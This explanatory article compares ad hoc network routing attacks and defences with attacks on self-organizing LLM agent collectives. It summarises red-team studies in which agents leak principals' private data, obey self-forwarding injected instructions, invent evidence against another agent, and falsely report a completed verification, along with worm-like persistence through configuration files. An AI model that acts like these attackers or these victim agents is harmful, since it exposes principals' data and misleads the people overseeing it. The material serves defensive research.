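# Lessons from ad hoc network routing attacks for self-organizing AI agent swarms

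## What is an ad hoc network, and how does a collective of AI agents resemble one?

An ad hoc network is a network without fixed infrastructure, in which each device also relays traffic for others. If the devices move, it is a mobile ad hoc network, or MANET. The US defence research agency DARPA sponsored the first MANET, a packet radio network called PRNET, in the early 1970s, and cheap Wi-Fi cards made the subject popular at universities from the mid-1990s. From about 2000, researchers studied what happens when some of the devices are hostile. They described a family of attacks on how these networks find paths, and built defences from cryptography, mutual monitoring, reputation scores and methods for locating faults.

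Collectives of AI agents now share some of this structure. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) decides what to do next and can act on the decision, for example by sending a message, running code or buying a ticket. An agent collective is a group of agents that exchange messages and tasks, and it is self-organizing if the agents themselves decide who works with whom. Each agent acts for a person or an organisation, called its principal, and the agents in one collective may have different principals. A task can pass through several intermediaries that its originator did not choose and cannot observe, as a message can in a radio network without base stations. This similarity is the reason for going back to the older research, but many of its results depend on facts about radio and may not apply to agents.

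### Why the devices relay for one another

A radio transmitter has a limited range. A mobile phone only has to reach the nearest base station, and fixed equipment carries the traffic from there. Without base stations, two devices out of each other's range can communicate only if devices between them pass the traffic on. *Mitigating Routing Misbehavior in Mobile Ad Hoc Networks* (Marti, Giuli and colleagues) lists the situations in which this arises: the area may be too large for one base station, a base station on a battlefield may be too easy to destroy, a conference or wilderness expedition may be too short to justify one, or a disaster may have destroyed the existing equipment.

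Each participant in such a network is a node, and nodes within range of each other are neighbours. The topology is the pattern of which nodes can communicate directly, and it changes whenever a node moves or switches off. Because nodes don't start with a map of the topology, they need a routing protocol, a set of rules for finding a route (the chain of nodes that a message passes through) and noticing when that route has stopped working. Relaying messages uses a node's battery, computing time and bandwidth, and it also gives the node some power over other nodes' traffic.

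### Dynamic Source Routing on five nodes

Dynamic Source Routing (DSR) is one of the simpler protocols of this kind, and much of the security research started from it. David Johnson published the first design in 1994. The example below comes from the full specification, *The Dynamic Source Routing Protocol (DSR) for Mobile Ad Hoc Networks* (Johnson, Hu and Maltz, 2007).

Five nodes, A to E, are in a row, and each can receive signals only from the nodes next to it. A has a packet (a small unit of data) to send to E but no route to E.

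1. A puts the packet in a buffer and broadcasts a route request. The request names A as the initiator and E as the target, and carries an identification number and a list of the nodes passed so far. At this point the list holds only A.
2. B hears the request. B discards it if B has recently seen a request from A with the same number and target, or if B's own address is already on the list. Otherwise B adds its address and broadcasts the request again. C and D do the same in turn.
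3. E receives a request with the list A, B, C, D. E is the target, so it returns a route reply with a copy of that list. On Wi-Fi and similar radios the reply must travel back along the same nodes in reverse, which also tests whether every link works in both directions.
4. A stores the route in its cache and sends the waiting packet with the complete route written in the header. Each relay reads there which node comes next. This is the "source routing" of the name: the sender fixes the whole path.

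The rule about duplicates in step 2 keeps a request from circulating forever. It also means that each node processes only the first copy it receives and discards later ones, which an attacker can exploit by spreading requests faster than honest nodes do.

To detect broken links, each node that sends or forwards a packet must confirm that the next node received it. Often the radio hardware returns an acknowledgement automatically. Otherwise, B can listen for C forwarding the packet to D, or ask C for an explicit acknowledgement. If D has moved away, C receives no acknowledgement, repeats its request (twice, by default) and then treats the link to D as broken. C sends A a route error that names the link, and A deletes the link from its cache. If A has another route to E, it uses that one. If not, it starts a new discovery. C may also rescue the packet by writing a different route from its own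 cache into the header.

DSR has shortcuts that save transmissions. A node may store any route it overhears, and a node that already has a route to E may answer A's request in E's place. Johnson and colleagues designed DSR for networks of up to about two hundred nodes, with routes of perhaps five or ten hops (steps from one neighbour to the next). The shortcuts matter a good deal at that size because each route discovery may disturb the whole network.

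They also increase the number of statements that A accepts without proof. A accepts the reply's claim that B, C and D are neighbours in that order. It also accepts that a cached route exists when a node answers from its cache, and that a link has failed when a route error arrives. The specification provides no safeguards itself. Its security section assumes that all nodes take part "in good faith" and refers readers elsewhere for protection.

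AODV is one of two other protocols that recur in the literature. Perkins, Belding-Royer and Das (2003) specified it in *Ad hoc On-Demand Distance Vector (AODV) Routing*. Its nodes also search for a route only when they need one, but no packet carries the full path. Each node stores only the next hop towards a destination, the number of hops remaining, and a sequence number that the destination issues to mark how fresh the information is. A node must choose the route with the highest sequence number, so whichever node announces the highest number gets the traffic. The specification restricts AODV to networks whose nodes "can all trust each other".

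In OLSR, nodes send announcements at regular intervals, even when there is no data to send, so that they have routes to all known destinations without having to search for them. *Optimized Link State Routing Protocol (OLSR)* (Clausen and Jacquet, 2003) limits this traffic by having each node select a few neighbours, called multipoint relays, which together reach every node two hops away. Only those relays repeat the node's broadcasts.

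### Selfish nodes, outsiders and insiders

A packet that fails to arrive is weak evidence of an attack. Marti and colleagues give four reasons why a node might agree to forward packets and then not do it. It may be overloaded, without enough computing time, memory or bandwidth, or it may be broken by faulty software. It may also be selfish, saving its battery while expecting others to carry its traffic, or malicious, dropping packets to deny service. These can all look alike to neighbouring nodes, and the damage is the same. In simulations of 50 nodes on a field 670 metres square, average throughput fell by 16% to 32% when between 10% and 40% of the nodes misbehaved. Any node whose route runs through a misbehaving one loses far more than the rest, so the average understates the harm to it.

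Unlike a malicious node, a selfish node will not transmit merely to disrupt others, because doing so would use its energy without benefiting it.

The most important distinction among deliberate attackers is whether they hold valid credentials. *ODSBR* (Awerbuch, Curtmola and colleagues), which describes a protocol meant to survive attacks from within, makes this distinction. Outsiders, who have no credentials, can eavesdrop, inject packets or alter packets in transit, but encryption, authentication and integrity checks usually stop them. An insider, or Byzantine attacker, controls a node that the network has admitted and can make it behave in any way. Because mobile devices are easy to steal and their software has holes, someone who was never a legitimate member can become an insider by taking over a device and the cryptographic keys stored on it.

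From then on, authentication confirms only that a message comes from the node it names. A black hole, which is a node that takes part in the routing protocol but drops the data it is given, can sign every message properly and so pass every signature check.

Colluding insiders are stronger still, because they can vouch for one another. If two of them connect through a private channel and claim to be neighbours, only they can observe the link, and both lie about it. Enough well-placed colluders can occupy every path between two parts of a network. Awerbuch and colleagues therefore trust only the sender and the final recipient, and assume that at least one path between them is free of attackers. They count any significant loss or delay as a fault, whether the cause is breakdown or sabotage. This seems sensible for AI agents too, because their honest mistakes are frequent and hard to tell from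 bad intent.

### The same parts in an agent collective

*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes two main protocols for linking agents, both recent. Anthropic proposed the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data, and Google proposed the Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to connect agents to each other. In the survey's example, a traveller asks one agent to arrange a trip, and that agent deals with the agents of hotel and train companies. The agents may be anywhere on the Internet. They find one another by capability and then assign tasks.

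*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) goes as far as to call such coordination "structurally isomorphic" to an ad hoc network, with each agent as a host, its standing instructions as the host's service profile and its memory as the local cache. That is a premise of the paper's design, not a finding, and "isomorphic" is too strong a word for reasons that follow below. The basic correspondence is nonetheless easy to state:

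| Ad hoc network | Agent collective |
|---|---|
| Node: a device with a radio | An agent |
| Link: two devices within range of each other | Permission for one agent to message another |
| Route: the chain of nodes a packet passes through | The chain of delegation a task passes through |
| Route request: a search for a path to an address | A search for an agent able to do a task |
| Route announcement: a claim to reach a destination | A description of one's own skills |
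| Route error: a report that a link has failed | A report that a delegate has failed or refused |

In a longer version of the traveller example, the traveller's assistant, A, finds a trip-planning agent, B, through B's published description. B passes the hotel to a booking agent, C, and C leaves the payment to D. A chose B, but it may never learn that C and D exist. In this respect delegation is closer to AODV, where each node stores only the next hop of a route, than to DSR, where the sender has the whole path. Defences that need the sender to have the whole path will therefore be harder to transfer to agents.

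The classes of attacker in ad hoc networks also apply well to agent collectives. An outsider poses as another agent, a risk that Kong and colleagues list as agent spoofing. An insider is a properly registered agent whose principal is hostile or whose behaviour somebody has subverted. A selfish agent might do a delegated job badly to save its operator's computing budget, or steer a booking towards the company that runs it. An operator with several agents can also make them collude.

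The comparison in the row on announcements is looser than it looks. In a radio network, the destination is a particular device with its own address, and a node either has a working path to it or doesn't. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, a message goes to whichever agents have aims that match its content. Being "able to book a good hotel" is a matter of degree, several agents may honestly claim it, and there is no single correct destination that could contradict a false claim.

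Large collectives of AI agents have already operated outside the laboratory. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents divided up the work of an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to CBS News's *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* (2026). The research institute METR put the number that attacked the company directly at about 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

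### Where the likeness breaks down

**Agents rewrite what they pass on.** A radio relay may update a packet's header, but it should deliver the contents bit for bit. Anyone who holds a copy can therefore check for tampering by comparing the two, and in Marti and colleagues' scheme a node does this when it overhears its neighbour forwarding a packet. An intermediate agent's job is to summarise, split up or rephrase messages. If A asks for a quiet hotel near the station and C receives a request for a hotel near the station, B may have been careless or hostile, or may have known that every hotel there is quiet. A signature on A's original words proves what A wrote, but deciding whether B's version is fair still takes judgement about meaning.

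**A message can change how its receiver behaves.** A radio relay forwards a packet without acting on its contents. An LLM agent reads incoming text with the same model that chooses its next action, so it may follow instructions contained in a message. An honest agent with valid credentials can therefore become an insider by reading a message, and may pass the instructions on. Many of the older defences assume that the attacker holds some set of nodes and has to steal or hack each further one, and this undermines that assumption. A path that was free of attackers when a task started may not stay that way. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in multi-agent LLM systems, cites eleven works as primary evidence for attacks that propagate or persist, and seven for manipulation of routing or roles. Its entry for "peer / state steering" is "sparse", with four works on adjacent matters.

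**Agent identities are almost free to create.** A radio node is hardware that somebody has to buy, charge and carry to the right place. One device can pretend to be several, but it still transmits from one spot with one battery. A second agent may need only another copy of the same program under a new name, unless whoever runs the directory charges for entries or checks who is behind them. The older work on ad hoc networks often set this problem aside. Awerbuch and colleagues, for instance, assume a closed network in which an authority issues certificates, and they explicitly exclude the Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as many participants.

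**Distance does not limit links between agents.** Two radios are neighbours because they are near each other, and a signal needs a known minimum time to cover a given distance, so timing can reveal a link that spans too much ground. A link between agents is an entry in a list of permissions, which the agents or their operators can change from one minute to the next, and an agent can link to one on another continent as easily as to one in the same building. Several defences for radio networks also depend on every transmission reaching whoever is in range, whereas a message between two agents normally reaches only the addressee and the systems that carry it.

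**A platform can log everything.** This difference favours the defender. No node in a MANET sees all the traffic, so each must assess the others from the traffic it can overhear. When one company hosts a collective, every message and action can pass through its servers, so the company can keep a complete record, compare what B received with what B sent on, and cut B off. The advantage shrinks when the agents belong to different organisations, as with the traveller, the hotel and the railway, because each operator logs only its own part and has commercial and privacy reasons not to share that log.

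## What happened when researchers attacked a live network of AI agents?

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live network of agents that Microsoft hosted on an internal platform. The network had more than 100 agents, each acting for a human principal, and they had built up conversation histories and reputations over weeks. They ran on several OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5), and a timer activated each one every few minutes, so they acted without waiting for a person to ask.

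The agents posted in a public forum, sent direct messages, scheduled meetings, paid one another and traded goods. They could also vote posts up or down. Some protections were in place before the test. Agents with low scores lost access to certain tools, all agents had to wait 30 minutes between posts, and the platform limited their use of tools. The researchers then acted as an attacker.

### A message that forwarded itself

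In one experiment, each agent had access to its principal's wallet and private data. The attacker's only action was to send one agent a message in the form of a relay game. The instructions were to retrieve the private wallet data, send it back, choose another agent from the directory and forward the same instructions to it.

The message reached all six agents in the test group. Each disclosed the data, chose a new target and passed the message on. The message returned to the first agent after six hops and kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until agents reached their action limits. By then it had used more than 100 model calls, which the victims' principals paid for. The attack was a denial of service as well as a theft, since the agents may have needed that budget for other work.

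The closest counterpart in an ad hoc network is a flood of route requests. In DSR or AODV, an attacker can request routes to addresses that don't exist. No node can answer, so the request spreads through the whole network. With 50 nodes, one transmission by the attacker can cause 49 more, using battery power and airtime that legitimate traffic needs. The attacker then sends another request with a new identification number.

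Like the duplicate check, a hop limit helps keep floods within bounds, by restricting how far a request travels. The AODV specification, *RFC 3561* from the IETF (the Internet's main standards body), sets this limit with a "time to live" number in the packet header. Each relay subtracts one and discards the packet at zero. Honest nodes can save transmissions with an expanding ring search, in which they start with a low hop limit and raise it only if no reply arrives. The IETF's *AODVv2* (2025), a draft successor, does not cover this search but keeps basically the same method of discovery. A third rule, the rate limit, caps how many requests a node may start in a given time.

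These rules mainly prevent accidental overload, since AODV is meant for trusted nodes. A hostile node can set the highest hop limit and ignore the rate limit. Its neighbours then have to enforce the rate limit by counting the requests from each address and discarding the excess. This fails if the attacker can keep changing its address. Discarded requests also still occupy the radio channel near the attacker.

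In a flood, each node sends the message to all its neighbours, but in the relay game each agent forwarded it to one other agent, so the number of copies in circulation didn't grow. Unlike radio relays, the agents also carried out the instructions inside the message, so the attacker gained private data at every hop.

The ad hoc routing rules would therefore have helped unevenly. A duplicate check would have stopped the message when it returned to the first agent and prevented the later model calls, but by then all six agents had disclosed their data. A three-hop limit would have protected the agents further along the chain. A rate limit might well have missed the attack, because a hundred calls in twelve minutes, divided among six agents, is between one and two calls per agent per minute, which seems unremarkable for a busy agent.

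The limit on each agent's own activity ended the loop. To continue the game, an agent had to fetch the data, send it, consult the directory and write to the next agent. An agent with no actions left can't do any of this, whatever message it receives, so the limit works even if nobody has recognised the attack. But it takes effect only after the victims have used up their actions, much as a flood in a radio network would end when the relays' batteries ran out. It caps the resources an attack can use but does not protect the data.

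A network packet carries its hop count in a header field. An agent writes a new message at each hop, so to enforce a hop limit, the platform would also have to store the count outside the text and work out which incoming message led to each outgoing one. Microsoft Research recommends hop limits, rate limits and quarantine for suspected outbreaks, but did not test any of them.

### A planted accusation

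In another experiment, the attacker tried to damage one agent's reputation without leaving a trace. It manipulated a second agent into posting on the forum that the target was behaving suspiciously. It then nudged a few others to vote for the post and add invented support, but never posted anything itself.

The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and the accusing agent wrote 108 of them. The 30-minute wait between posts evidently did not apply to comments. Other agents made up evidence, including a claim that the target had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes. The accusing agent's principal had neither written nor approved the post, and nothing in the activity led back to the attacker.

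Hostile nodes can also file false reports in ad hoc networks that keep reputation scores. Researchers usually study how many hostile nodes a scoring system can tolerate, counting those the attacker controls. That count would have been far too low on Microsoft's platform, where agents the attacker did not control repeated the false reports and added false details with little prompting. Honest radio nodes don't tend to invent observations in this way just because their neighbours report them.

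### Three auditors who vouched for one another

In the next attack, the attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names, which required only the standard sign-up. Each agent wrote to a victim about the same made-up audit, in different words and at slightly different times, and named the other two as independent auditors who could confirm the story. A victim that tried to check the story would therefore ask another of the attacker's agents.

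Many agents complied. One received messages from all three accounts within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had exchanged direct messages with, a summary of each conversation, timestamps and message counts. Another worked through a checklist and disclosed its earlier interactions. A third ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own system prompt, the standing instructions it reads first. One agent reported completing the verification, although the system logs contained no sign of this.

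This was a Sybil attack, closely resembling those on ad hoc networks. The three accounts also behaved like the colluding insiders that Awerbuch and colleagues describe. False identities in a radio network typically give an attacker more places on routes or more votes, but the false auditors gained private information directly and, in one case, lasting influence over a legitimate agent's instructions.

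Some agents refused. One wrote that "a chorus is not a credential", and another described the approach as "social engineering by consensus".

### Questions passed through an intermediary

In the last of the four attacks, the target was an agent whose principal had entrusted it with details of a disability accommodation, a medical schedule, a preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact. The attacker sent one direct message to a different agent and never wrote to the target. The message told the other agent that it was the target's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about the target's setup and report back.

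The intermediary rewrote the message instead of forwarding it. It added a friendly introduction, said it wanted to be useful, and expanded the short instruction into a questionnaire. Over five messages the target disclosed all four pieces of information, and the intermediary passed them to the attacker. The intermediary's principal did not know what it was doing. Agents elsewhere on the platform gave the attacker summaries of other agents' private messages, and some forwarded invented security alerts to their human principals.

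Honest relays in an ad hoc network also carry an attacker's packets, but those packets normally keep the original sender's address. Even if the attacker forges the address, the relays do not replace the message with one of their own. Here the intermediary wrote the questions itself, so its signature on them would have been valid. Finding the attacker would have required connecting the instruction the intermediary received with the different text it sent. Only the platform's operator could have done that, so Microsoft Research recommends provenance logs and tracing across agents.

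### The agents that resisted

A few agents became more cautious without specific instructions. One began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content, although its system prompt contained only a general instruction to protect its principal's private data. After the researchers' attacks set off a discussion on the forum, another agent wrote a manifesto on privacy that became one of the top posts. Other agents later repeated the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before, and new agents picked up the same norms before they had faced any attack.

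This is encouraging, but the warnings spread through the same posts and votes as the false accusation. A forum that rewards whatever other agents already support can amplify either. There was also no comparison group without the manifesto, so it's hard to say how much of the later resistance the manifesto caused.

The study covers only one platform, and the self-forwarding message involved only six agents. Microsoft Research gives no success rate for the false audit beyond "many", does not separate the results by model, and did not test the same attack with and without a particular defence. The attacks show that these failures can happen among agents with established histories, but not how common they would be elsewhere or what would reduce them.

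### Experiments on containing the spread

Other researchers did compare defences in 2026, though on test installations and in simulations. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent's exposure to unsafe behaviour from its adoption of that behaviour. A defender can reduce exposure by restricting which agents can communicate, or reduce adoption by training agents to reject what they receive.

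A written warning is the easiest way to make agents less likely to adopt self-spreading ideas. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, used an LLM to evolve messages that persuade agents to adopt an idea or action and pass it on. In one setting, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their conversation history, keeping only their files. Adding a paragraph about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions made the agents almost completely immune, even when the researchers evolved new messages to overcome the warning. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded an agent that had already adopted the idea to remove the instructions for spreading it from its files.

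In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found written rules much less effective. They attacked OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal agents with over 40,000 active instances. In the attack, a message, web page or add-on induces an agent to copy the attacker's instructions into a configuration file that it reads at every start. The agent then runs the attacker's command whenever it restarts and passes the instructions to agents it meets. Across four models without defences, this full cycle succeeded in 65% of trials. General advice to be careful reduced the success rate to 55%, a rule to treat outside content as data to 53%, and an explicit ban on changing configuration files at the request of outsiders to 37%. When the ban failed, the most common reason was that the model read it in the same file as the attacker's instructions, gave both equal authority and followed the more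 concrete one.

The two studies used different models and attacks, and Zhang and colleagues allowed an infected agent up to three attempts of eight turns each. A warning seems worth including, but its effect on one set of models is a poor predictor of its effect on another.

Controls outside the model gave clearer results. The table gives the share of trials in which each stage of the attack succeeded.

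| Stage | No added control | Commands restricted | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions saved in the configuration file | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Attacker's command ran | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Instructions passed on | 76% | 70% | 0% |

Restricting commands stopped the immediate harm, but the agents continued to infect others. The sandbox ran the agent's tools in a temporary container, so changes to the configuration file disappeared at the end of the session, which broke the infection cycle at its first stage. Zhang and colleagues found 50 user backups and active deployments on the code-sharing site GitHub, and none had the sandbox switched on.

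Saved instructions also weaken the case for hop limits. A hop count applies to only one message. An infected agent that wakes up the next day and writes to a new contact starts a new message, so the count would presumably restart.

Limiting the number of contacts is more promising if the operator also cleans up quickly. Zhang and colleagues modelled an outbreak in which each infected agent meets k others per cycle, infects each with probability s, and has a probability g of being clean again by the next cycle. The infected share settles at

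1 − c/b, where b = ln(1 + k·s) and c = −ln(1 − g).

With five contacts per cycle and 5% of infections cleared, between 95% and 97% of agents remain infected, depending on the model they run on. Clearing half of all infections each cycle still leaves 37% to 58% of agents infected. The formula implies that an outbreak dies out only if k·s is less than g/(1 − g). At the study's average success rate of 63%, an operator who clears half the infections each cycle must keep contacts below about 1.6 per cycle. An operator who clears 5% would have to limit each agent to about one contact every twelve cycles, which would make most collectives useless.

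This calculation assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts, but real networks are less even. In their survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) identify network structure, routing rules and shared memory as the factors that determine how fast a compromise spreads. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested structure directly with teams of six coding agents. When the infected agent could write to only one other agent, and only that agent could reach the rest, adoption was low because the idea usually failed at the second hop. However, they had evolved the messages in fully connected teams, so an attacker who prepared for the bottleneck might do better.

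Controlling messages between agents does not stop an attack that spreads through files. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated personal assistants that could not communicate with each other. Their users exchanged reports and other documents, and asked the assistants to read and write them. Instructions hidden in one document entered an assistant's memory, and the assistant, helped by a web service the attacker ran, put them into documents it wrote later. In simulations with 30 assistants, the attack reached 60% to 100% of them, depending on the model.

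The infection spread very unevenly. 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Screening the most widely shared documents first could therefore prevent a large part of an outbreak with little effort, although the researchers did not test this. They did test a classifier that checks whether an instruction about to be saved to memory seems to come from someone other than the user. It flagged every infected memory from the main attack and wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. Restricting assistants to a list of permitted web addresses would cut off the attacker's service, but an assistant could still try to copy the instructions from memory.

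Quarantining an infected agent is therefore harder than disconnecting a faulty radio. Restarting it is not enough, since in all 90 of Zhang and colleagues' persistence trials the malicious instructions were still in the configuration file after five restarts. Erasing its memory is not enough either, because an infected document can infect it again. In one simulation, a single document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps. Papadopoulos and colleagues add that a defender may have to reset most infected agents at once, or the remaining ones will reinfect the others. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues for isolating the affected machines, revoking the agents' credentials, switching off automatic forwarding, and rebuilding stored files from protected backups. An operator could do all of this without first understanding how the attack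 works, but no experiment yet supports the argument.

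## How does an attacker get other nodes' traffic to pass through it?

Microsoft's researchers began their attacks by sending messages to agents. An attacker can also wait for other nodes to send it their traffic, if it can influence how they choose routes. A node that only drops the traffic that passes through it does little damage. *On Vulnerability and Protection of Ad Hoc On-demand Distance Vector Protocol* (Wang, Lu and Bhargava, 2004) reports that one such node caused a loss of about 3% of packets in a network with 30 nodes and 25 connections. When a single hostile node also attracted traffic with false information, the loss rose to as much as 75%.

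Radio attackers have three main ways to attract traffic. They can lie about their routes, forward route requests faster than honest nodes, or connect two distant places with a hidden link.

### False replies in AODV

AODV, like DSR, lets a node that already has a route to E answer a request in E's place. Under Perkins and colleagues' rules, a node chooses the route from the reply with the highest sequence number or, if the numbers are equal, the route with fewer hops.

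Suppose that A requests a route to E, whose true sequence number is 41, and that a hostile node, M, receives the request.

1. M replies at once that it is one hop from E, and gives the sequence number 90. M has no route to E at all.
2. The nodes between M and A store this route as they pass the reply back. A stores it too and starts sending data.
3. E's honest reply arrives with the number 41. A ignores it, because 41 is lower than 90.
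4. M drops A's packets.
5. Another node asks for a route to E. One of the nodes that stored M's route answers in good faith, and the new traffic also goes to M.

M is now a black hole. It could also have falsified only the hop count and given the correct sequence number. This would mislead only nodes that are closer to M than to E, since the others already have a shorter route.

The AODV specification lets A set a flag that allows only E to answer. This wouldn't stop M, because a reply has no field that names the node that wrote it, so M can pose as E. The lie is also difficult to trace, because the reply travels from one node to the next instead of going out to everyone, and normally only one of M's neighbours receives it directly from M.

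Wang and colleagues simulated both lies with 30 moving nodes on a field one kilometre square. One attacker answered every request it received and dropped the data that followed. When all connections led to the same destination, the false hop count caused the loss of about 45% of packets and deceived fewer than half of the nodes. The false sequence number caused the loss of about 75% and deceived up to 70% of the nodes, with roughly the same number of false replies. The losses were smaller when every node was both a sender and a destination, because each node then broadcast its own requests, from which the others learned true routes.

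A forged sequence number can reveal the attack. Only E may raise its own number, so a request for a route to E should never contain a number more than one above E's. When a false route breaks, A broadcasts a new request that includes the forged number, and if this request reaches E, E can detect the forgery. In one simulation of 1,000 seconds, a node under attack detected this 11 times. But E can't detect the forgery until the false route breaks, which may take a long time, or at all if its own number has overtaken the forged one by then. An attacker that predicted E's number closely could presumably stay within the limit, although A would then choose its route less often.

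### Forwarding requests too fast

Perkins and colleagues noticed that ignoring duplicate route requests can cause trouble even without an attacker. If the first copy arrives over a link that works in only one direction, the reply cannot go back the same way, and the node has already ignored the copies that came by better paths. As a remedy, a node that fails to deliver a reply to a neighbour ignores that neighbour's requests for a while.

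A rushing attack causes a similar failure on purpose. Honest nodes usually wait a short random time before they repeat a broadcast, so that neighbours don't all transmit at once. M skips the wait, so its copy reaches the nodes around E before the honest copies do. These nodes forward M's copy and discard the rest. Every request that reaches E has then passed through M, so every route that A learns includes M.

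*Rushing Attacks and Defense in Wireless Ad Hoc Network Routing Protocols* (Hu, Perrig and Johnson, 2003) reports that DSR and AODV cannot find routes longer than two hops under this attack. Two-hop routes can still be found because the one node between A and E hears the request directly from A, before M can repeat it. The attack also works against Ariadne, ARAN and SAODV, three protocols that authenticate routing messages, because a valid signature does not show that a request took the best path. Even a relatively weak attacker can carry it out.

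A node can remove the advantage of speed by collecting several copies of a request and forwarding one at random, so M's copy is only one of several that it might pick. Hu and colleagues developed a defence along these lines, called Rushing Attack Prevention. Waiting for several copies slows route discovery, so it makes sense to use the defence only when the ordinary method has failed to find a working route.

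### Wormholes

A wormhole is a hidden link that makes two distant parts of a network appear adjacent. The attacker puts one radio, X, near node A and another, Y, near node E, and connects them by cable or long-range directional radio. X records the packets it receives and sends them to Y, which retransmits them unchanged. X can also forward each bit as it arrives, without waiting for the end of the packet.

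Hu, Perrig and Johnson, in *Wormhole Attacks in Wireless Networks*, explain what this does to DSR and AODV.

1. A broadcasts a route request for E. X hears it and sends it through the hidden link.
2. Y transmits the request. E's neighbours take it for a transmission by A itself and conclude that A is within range.
3. They forward this copy and discard the copies that arrive later over honest paths.
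4. E's reply returns through the wormhole, and A stores a route that lists only honest nodes.
5. The attacker can now read any unencrypted data that A sends to E, drop all of it, or drop only selected packets.

X and Y do not appear in the route, and they need no cryptographic keys. Since they don't change the packets, every signature remains valid, and encrypting the traffic doesn't prevent the attack. As long as the attacker forwards everything, the wormhole helps the network by shortening routes. If the attacker stops forwarding data but keeps tunneling route requests, A cannot find any other route to E.

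Protocols that announce links at regular intervals have the same weakness. In OLSR, nodes discover their neighbours from short "hello" messages. If an attacker tunnels node A's hello messages to a distant node B, and B's to A, both nodes record a link that doesn't exist.

The harm can spread well beyond those two nodes. In DSDV, an older protocol, each node regularly broadcasts its distance to every destination. Suppose the shortest real route from A to B has eight hops. A node three hops from A must then be at least five hops from B. Because of the wormhole, A announces that B is one hop away, so this node calculates a distance of four hops and sends its traffic for B towards A. If the attacker tunnels only the announcements, none of that traffic arrives. In general, a false link between A and B stops every node within n hops of A from reaching B if the shortest real route between A and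 B has at least 2n + 2 hops.

Wormholes also work outside ad hoc networks. A thief can unlock a parked car by relaying the radio exchange between the car and its wireless key when the key is far away.

### Packet leashes

A signature proves who wrote a packet, but the receiver also needs to know how far the packet has just travelled. Hu and colleagues therefore add a "packet leash" to each packet, which is information that limits how far it may travel in one transmission. Each hop needs a new leash, and the receiver discards a packet that has come too far.

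With a geographical leash, the sender includes its position, ps, and the time of sending, ts. The receiver has its own position, pr, and the time of arrival, tr, and calculates an upper limit on the distance between them:

distance ≤ ||ps − pr|| + 2ν(tr − ts + Δ) + δ

The first term is the straight-line distance between the two positions. In the others, ν is the maximum speed of any node, Δ is the largest possible difference between two clocks, and δ is the largest error in relative position. The speed is doubled because both nodes may have been moving apart.

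Hu and colleagues give an example with a radio range of 300 metres, a top speed of 50 metres per second, a position error of 3 metres and a clock error of one millisecond. Movement adds only 0.2 metres to the distance limit, and the position error adds 3 metres. If a packet came through a wormhole from two kilometres away, the receiver would calculate a limit of about 2,003 metres and reject the packet. The effect on honest nodes is small, since their usable radio range shrinks by at most 6.2 metres.

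A temporal leash needs no positions but much more accurate clocks. The sender gives the packet an expiry time, te:

te = ts + L/c − Δ

Here L is the greatest distance the packet may travel and c is the speed of light, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond. If L is 250 metres, light takes about 833 nanoseconds to cover it. With a clock error of up to 100 nanoseconds, the packet is valid for 833 − 100 = 733 nanoseconds.

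The subtraction allows for a receiver whose clock is slow. If the clock is 100 nanoseconds behind the sender's, the receiver accepts packets until 833 nanoseconds after they were sent, by which time the signal can have travelled at most 250 metres. If the clock is 100 nanoseconds ahead, packets expire after 633 nanoseconds, or 190 metres, so the receiver may reject packets from honest neighbours between 190 and 250 metres away.

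A packet takes at least 10,000 nanoseconds to travel through a wormhole three kilometres long, more than 13 times its permitted lifetime. The attacker can't reduce this minimum with better equipment, because no signal travels faster than light.

A temporal leash is useless if L is smaller than cΔ, the distance light travels during the clock error. That distance is 30 metres for an error of 100 nanoseconds, but 300 metres for an error of one microsecond, which is more than the range in the example. Clocks set by GPS can agree to within 183 nanoseconds. With a radio range of 250 metres, a strict receiver then accepts every packet from less than 140 metres away, but only some from between 140 and 250 metres. A lenient receiver accepts all honest packets but allows a wormhole to add up to 110 metres to the range.

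Hu and colleagues recommend geographical leashes when the position error δ is smaller than cΔ and the nodes have enough computing power and bandwidth, and temporal leashes otherwise. Geographical leashes also let nodes that know how radio waves spread over the terrain detect a tunnel through a mountain, even if its ends are close together. If nodes sign their positions, anyone who overhears an attacker claiming to be in two places at once can prove it to others.

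The receiver must be able to check that nobody has altered the time in the packet. Conventional signatures were too slow because each took about 10 milliseconds on the processors of the time, while the exact moment of transmission may be available to a Wi-Fi sender only about 20 microseconds in advance. Hu and colleagues designed a faster method, TIK, in which each sender has a series of secret keys that expire on a published schedule. A packet begins with a check value, which the sender calculates with one of these keys, and ends with the key. The receiver uses its clock to confirm that the sender had not yet released the key when the check value arrived, so nobody else could have forged the value. A packet delayed by a wormhole will usually arrive too late to pass this test. On an ordinary Wi-Fi network, checking a packet took about 30 simple calculations, which a handheld computer of the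 time could manage.

Leashes work only if senders are honest. A node admitted to the network can write a false time or position into its packets, or give its keys to whoever runs the wormhole, so leashes do not stop wormholes between two compromised nodes.

### Looking for wormholes in the pattern of links

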